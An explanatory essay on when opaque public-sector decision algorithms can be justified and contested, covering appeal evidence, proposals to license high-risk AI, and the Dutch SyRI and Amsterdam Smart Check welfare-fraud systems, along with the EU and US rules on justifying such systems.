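The most relevant cases are those in which challengers had only partial access to a system. They had seen its outputs, or could infer patterns from overall figures, but could not see its inputs or logic. They still won almost every case that reached a result. In 2023, for example, a US government agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after patterns across applications showed that its software was filtering out older applicants.

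The table does not show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and only 11 of the cases without access had ended. Stewart also did all the coding alone, and in borderline cases treated challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims. Stewart could therefore have coded a case as having partial access partly because it was strong.

These figures also don't show how often ordinary appeals succeed, since most disputes never reach a court. Even a high success rate on appeal can be misleading. If the agency wrongly cuts 100 people's benefits, ten of them appeal and nine win, 90% of appeals succeed but 91 people still don't have their money.

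### Individual and collective challenges

A reviewer who hears one appeal at a time may restore payments to 30 self-employed people without noticing that they are all self-employed. Individual appeals also have little effect on a policy that the agency applies correctly. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts about a model that the French benefits agency CAF uses to predict welfare fraud among 13 million households. The experts stressed that explanations and rights to contest are ineffective if the policy behind a system is flawed. Civil society organisations challenged CAF's model publicly, alleging in October 2024 that it discriminated against marginalised groups.

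Some people who read the fictional rental letter similarly thought that challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group, though they would have dealt with their own cases first. A group could compare cases, look for repeated errors and get help from members who understood the technology.

However, a group of wrongly flagged people knows nothing about the people the system did not flag, and the police statistics in the Bridges case had the same gap. If 70 of the 160 applicants the city agency investigated needlessly are self-employed, the group can't tell whether that is disproportionate without knowing how many self-employed people are among the 1,600 whose applications are in order. To find out, it needs the agency's totals, but not an explanation of how the model works.

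Collective challenges can also take years, so someone who can't pay this month's rent needs a quick individual appeal as well. Kolářová and Schmude argue that institutions should remain responsible for checking whether decisions are correct. They compare leaving this to individuals with cookie banners, which burden users and lead many to give up their rights. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* recommends reviews that begin without a complaint, for instance after a software update. When Epic replaced its sepsis model, hospitals had to test the new version locally even though no patient had contested anything. The benefit agency could recheck its error rates for each group whenever it retrains its model, which would also protect applicants who never appeal.

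## When an opaque system should not be used

An agency that keeps rechecking its model also has to decide what result would make it stop using the model. Under one proposed limit, using a system is ethically questionable if the deployer can justify none of three things: the system's goal, training data and consequences. That leaves open what the agency should do when it can justify one or two of them, or doesn't yet know how many it can justify.

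### What the claim rules out

Let *G*, *D* and *C* stand for the statements that the deployer can justify the system's goal, data and consequences. The claim is

if not *G* and not *D* and not *C*, then using the system is ethically questionable

Each statement can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The claim rules out using a system in only one of them and doesn't settle the other seven. A driver with no licence, no insurance and no brakes should stay off the road, but it doesn't follow that a driver with a licence and no brakes may drive. In the same way, an agency can't conclude that its model is acceptable just because its goal is good.

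The verdict is also mild, because calling a use "ethically questionable" means only that the agency owes its critics an answer, not that it is acting wrongly.

A stricter claim replaces "and" with "or", so that failure on any one ground makes the use questionable. Seven of the eight combinations of passing and failing are then questionable. The choice between the two claims depends on whether strength on one ground can make up for weakness on another.

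### Whether one ground can make up for another

Evidence of good consequences is the hardest of the three justifications to do without. Suppose the city agency has a good goal and lawful, carefully checked data, but its model finds no more irregularities than random selection would. The goal is still worth pursuing, but it is not a reason to keep using a model that doesn't help. The main exception is a short trial, which an agency runs to find out what the consequences are.

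Good results can make up for limited coverage in the data, but they cannot justify using records that the agency had no right to use, such as the hospital files.

A system bought for a bad goal is harder to judge when its results are good. Suppose managers bought the model to frighten people out of claiming, but it mostly finds underpayments, which the agency then corrects. Applicants are better off, so it would be odd to switch the model off for their sake. The managers' goal still matters because they will choose the next training target and have reason to pick one that ignores underpayments. The results therefore support keeping the model only if someone else chooses that target.

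When a system's goal is harmful, better performance makes things worse. If a city wanted to drive out an ethnic minority, for example, a more accurate model would do more harm. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI outright for certain purposes, including some kinds of social scoring, and a developer can't escape the ban by showing that its system works well.

The stricter claim is therefore closer to the truth. An opaque system should stay in use only if its purpose and consequences are defensible. Faults in its data are excusable only if they turn out not to matter and violate no one's rights.

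### Shown to be wrong, or not shown to be right

"Cannot be justified" may mean that someone has shown the system to be unjustifiable, or only that nobody has yet shown it to be justified.

Suppose half of the investigations that caseworkers open find an irregularity. The agency then investigates 20 files flagged by its model and finds irregularities in 12. That is 60%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the agency cannot yet tell whether the model does better or worse than its caseworkers. If 240 of 400 flags were right, the plausible range would narrow to 55–65%, which would show that the model does better.

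Many public systems are still at the 20-file stage. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited five years of decisions from a working public employment system. It notes that there is little evidence on how such systems behave once organisations use them.

New evidence can overturn any justification, so certainty is too much to require. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) accepts that justifications are provisional and sets two conditions. A justification must convince the people it addresses, and whoever gives it must actively seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. By this standard, an agency that has never invited criticism can't cite the lack of objections as support.

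What an agency should do while it is unsure depends partly on what waiting costs. Suppose it can find out in *t* months whether its model is better than its caseworkers, either by running the model on files without acting on the results or by using it and watching closely. Let *p* be the chance that the model is better, *B* the harm it would then prevent each month, and *H* the harm it would add each month if it is worse. The average gain from starting at once is

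*t* × [*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*]

An agency may have to decide whether to start using a model now or wait three months. If there is a 70% chance that the model is better, and it would prevent 60 needless investigations a month if it is but add 100 a month if it isn't, starting now would avoid an average of 3 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100), or 36, needless investigations over the three months. If a bad model would add 150 a month instead, starting now would cause an average of nine more, and the agency should wait.

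High stakes aren't automatically a reason to wait. If each needless investigation does ten times as much damage, *B* and *H* both grow tenfold, because caseworkers' mistakes hurt people too. Higher stakes do make it worth spending more on the test.

The decision can depend on whether errors can be reversed. *H* is smaller if the agency can quickly repay everyone it wrongs, and much larger if the model could wrongly stop a thousand payments overnight, which no caseworker could do. Where caseworkers make poor decisions, a new model is more likely to be an improvement, and delaying it does more harm.

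### The case for unlawfulness by default

Policymakers tend to presume that a company's AI is legal and to investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose the opposite presumption for high-risk AI, so that uncertain cases are decided against the system. Under this rule of "unlawfulness by default", those responsible for a system would have to prove, before using or selling it, that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

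None of the five demands a full trace of the model's calculations. In the benefit check, they might come down to these questions:

- Security: could an outsider alter the scores or steal the files?
- Non-discrimination: whom does the model wrongly flag, and how often?
- Accuracy: are the records right, and do the flags lead to real irregularities?
- Appropriateness: is this a proper use of a model at all?
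- Correctability: can an applicant get a mistake put right?

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) turns the idea into a licensing scheme. It places the burden mainly on the companies that develop and supply AI, though it also mentions users. A public authority would examine the justification before the system went on sale, the public could read a summary, and audits or renewals could catch companies that later broke their promises.

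Malgieri and Pasquale argue for checks before launch mainly because penalties come too late. Regulators have fewer resources than the companies they oversee, and a large company can treat a fine as a business expense. Stopping a system once people rely on it can also hurt them. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users reported distress at losing it. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but a check before launch might have avoided the dilemma.

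A licence would cover a particular use of a system, not the system itself. Researchers have found that tremors too slight for a person to notice in mouse movements can help identify people likely to have Parkinson's disease. A health service could get a licence to use this for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal might also allow face recognition for finding terrorists but not for catching benefit cheats.

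Fairness would be hard to prove under this proposal. A model generally can't be fair on every measure at once, so the regulator would have to say which measure counts. Some discrimination may also be impossible to detect by testing before launch. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says people can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred.

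### What delay costs

Malgieri and Pasquale answer objections about weak regulators and free speech, but say little about the people who would have benefited from a system while the company waited for its licence. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening. If that difference held elsewhere, a health service that screened 100,000 women during a year's delay would miss about 140 cancers that it could have found with AI. Doctors would find most of them later, but some would be harder to treat by then.

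A presumption against new systems also protects old practices that nobody ever had to justify. For example, a city needs no licence to let its caseworkers pick files on a hunch. This is the double-standard dispute again, except that here the people harmed by the lower standard could be counted. An even-handed regulator would ask for the caseworkers' error rates too, and would refuse the model only if it did worse than the caseworkers or if nobody could tell whether it did.

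A weaker version of the case for proof before use still holds despite this objection. An agency can answer many of the questions before it builds anything. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) lists questions for checking whether the prediction task is legitimate and the data suitable. The agency can answer the rest by running its model on incoming files without letting the scores affect anyone. A licensing authority could also permit limited trials. A good rule would then delay a useful system by months, and an agency that found even this too slow would have to show what harm the delay was causing.

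### Systems that fail on their own terms

Some critics think the doubtful cases include a whole class of systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines the class as systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, where someone makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. Examples include tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or a student will drop out.

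Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that if a system doesn't deliver what its developers promised, they have no claim to the power it gives them. The argument adopts no particular theory of legitimacy. They also list seven recurring flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail for defendants who seem likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so |
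| The training target differs from what people care about | The American health-care algorithm predicted costs instead of needs |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately | Epic's sepsis model did far worse in outside tests than its maker had reported |
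| Technical fixes don't remove the causes of unequal performance | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the promised savings | A Dutch system wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often because of wrong data that they could not get corrected |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

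Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 systems that might belong to the class, and studied eight closely. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. They conclude that people should treat any system of this kind as illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws, and they supply 27 questions for the developer to answer.

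The pattern is striking, but Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because they were particularly consequential, not at random, and some of the evidence is circumstantial. A list of flaws also doesn't show how large each one is, or whether the alternative is better. Human judges, for example, also predict reoffending badly. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harms.

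They suggest that an institution could instead use simple published categories, draw lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or deal with the shortage that made it want predictions. They would demand a stronger justification from a public body than from a private firm, and for a burden such as detention than for an opportunity such as a university place. They would also demand more where people can't go elsewhere.

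The benefit check falls outside their definition because any irregularity already exists when the application arrives, so the objection that nobody can predict the future has little force against it. The other flaws could all still apply, and the check burdens people who have no other agency to turn to. But a critic would have to prove that this particular model has those flaws, because it doesn't belong to the class that the definition covers.

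### SyRI: a system nobody could check

Two Dutch welfare systems ended for different reasons. SyRI combined records from bodies including the tax authority, welfare agencies and municipalities. A central bureau replaced names with codes and compared the records with a secret risk model. It then restored the names in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the ministry for a further secret analysis.

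The Hague District Court accepted the goal but objected to the data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the court called social security a pillar of Dutch society and thought it sensible to use new technology against fraud. However, the law allowed 17 broad categories of personal information, so officials could analyse almost anything, and the people concerned had no right to be told.

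SyRI's consequences were unknown because the government withheld the risk model from the public, parliament and even the judges, arguing that fraudsters would learn to evade it. The court saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background, especially as officials had used it only in deprived neighbourhoods, but it did not find that this had happened. It held that the legislation was too hard to check for anyone to conclude that such an intrusion into private life was necessary and proportionate.

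The court ruled against SyRI because the state had not justified its intrusion on privacy, as human rights law requires. The judgment offers little guidance on complex AI, because the court saw no sign that SyRI used deep learning. SyRI was opaque because the government kept its workings secret, and the government could have fixed that by releasing some documents.

### Smart Check: a system that everyone could check

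Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out benefit applications that deserved investigation, a job that caseworkers did by hand. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It chose an interpretable model with 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or age. It also gave the code to journalists who asked for it, and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

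Critics objected to the goal from the start. In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). The city dropped some inputs at the council's suggestion but continued the experiment.

The data were weaker than the goal. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it reflected the choices of the caseworkers who had started them. More than half of those cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

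In a first test, which had no effect on applicants, experts re-examined the flagged applications. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and men 14% more likely than women. The caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals. The data scientists then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap between nationalities almost vanished. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

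In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The results were poor:

- It sent more people for investigation than before, when the aim had been to send fewer.
- Its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been.
- It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, which reversed the bias in the first test.

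The first fault may have been easy to fix. Lighthouse Reports thinks the score needed for a flag was too low, as one would expect of a model trained on unusually suspicious cases. The new bias was harder to explain and might have been partly chance. If half of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a gap of 22% would mean 98 wrongly flagged women against 80 men. A difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike.

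The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The alderman in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023. He judged bias by the standard the court had applied to SyRI, and he also stopped the pilot because the model had missed its performance targets. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

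Smart Check failed even though it was open and its model was interpretable. Anyone could see which 15 facts raised a score, but not which groups the model would wrongly flag the following summer. Openness did allow the city and outsiders to discover the failure within months, before the system spread. But published information can still be inaccurate. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, still said in September 2025 that the model could judge applications better than staff, although the entry lists the system as out of use.

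Stopping the model also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. One of the data scientists called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point. If a gap between men and women was reason enough to stop the model, the city owed its residents a plan for the same gap in the caseworkers' decisions. It promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times.

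### Rules that make use depend on justification

As of late 2026, several rules allow a system to be used only if its use can be justified. The EU's AI Act sets this condition for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. If the provider can't reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges acceptable, the system should not go on the market.

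The provider sets out its case in a technical file. US federal agencies must write a similar document for "high-impact" AI under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

| Ground | EU technical documentation | US impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The intended purpose and what the system optimises | The intended purpose and expected benefit |
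| Data | Where the training data came from and how the provider prepared them | The quality and suitability of the data |
| Consequences | Test results, including accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable risks | Possible effects on the public, including on privacy and civil rights |

Both documents cover all three grounds, and neither depends on tracing how the system reached each output. They differ in what happens after a failure. Under M-25-21, agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. But the agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct the agency's work. The memorandum also doesn't bind states or cities.

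The EU rules have wider reach but do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. An amendment has moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. For most of the listed uses, providers will assess their own compliance. They will give the technical file to the authorities on request, but not to the public. Malgieri and Pasquale criticised this in the draft law because applicants can't use a justification they never see to challenge a decision.

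Six US companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. If one of them supplies the city agency's language model, the agency could learn something about its supplier from an audit, but it would still have to justify using the model on its own applicants.
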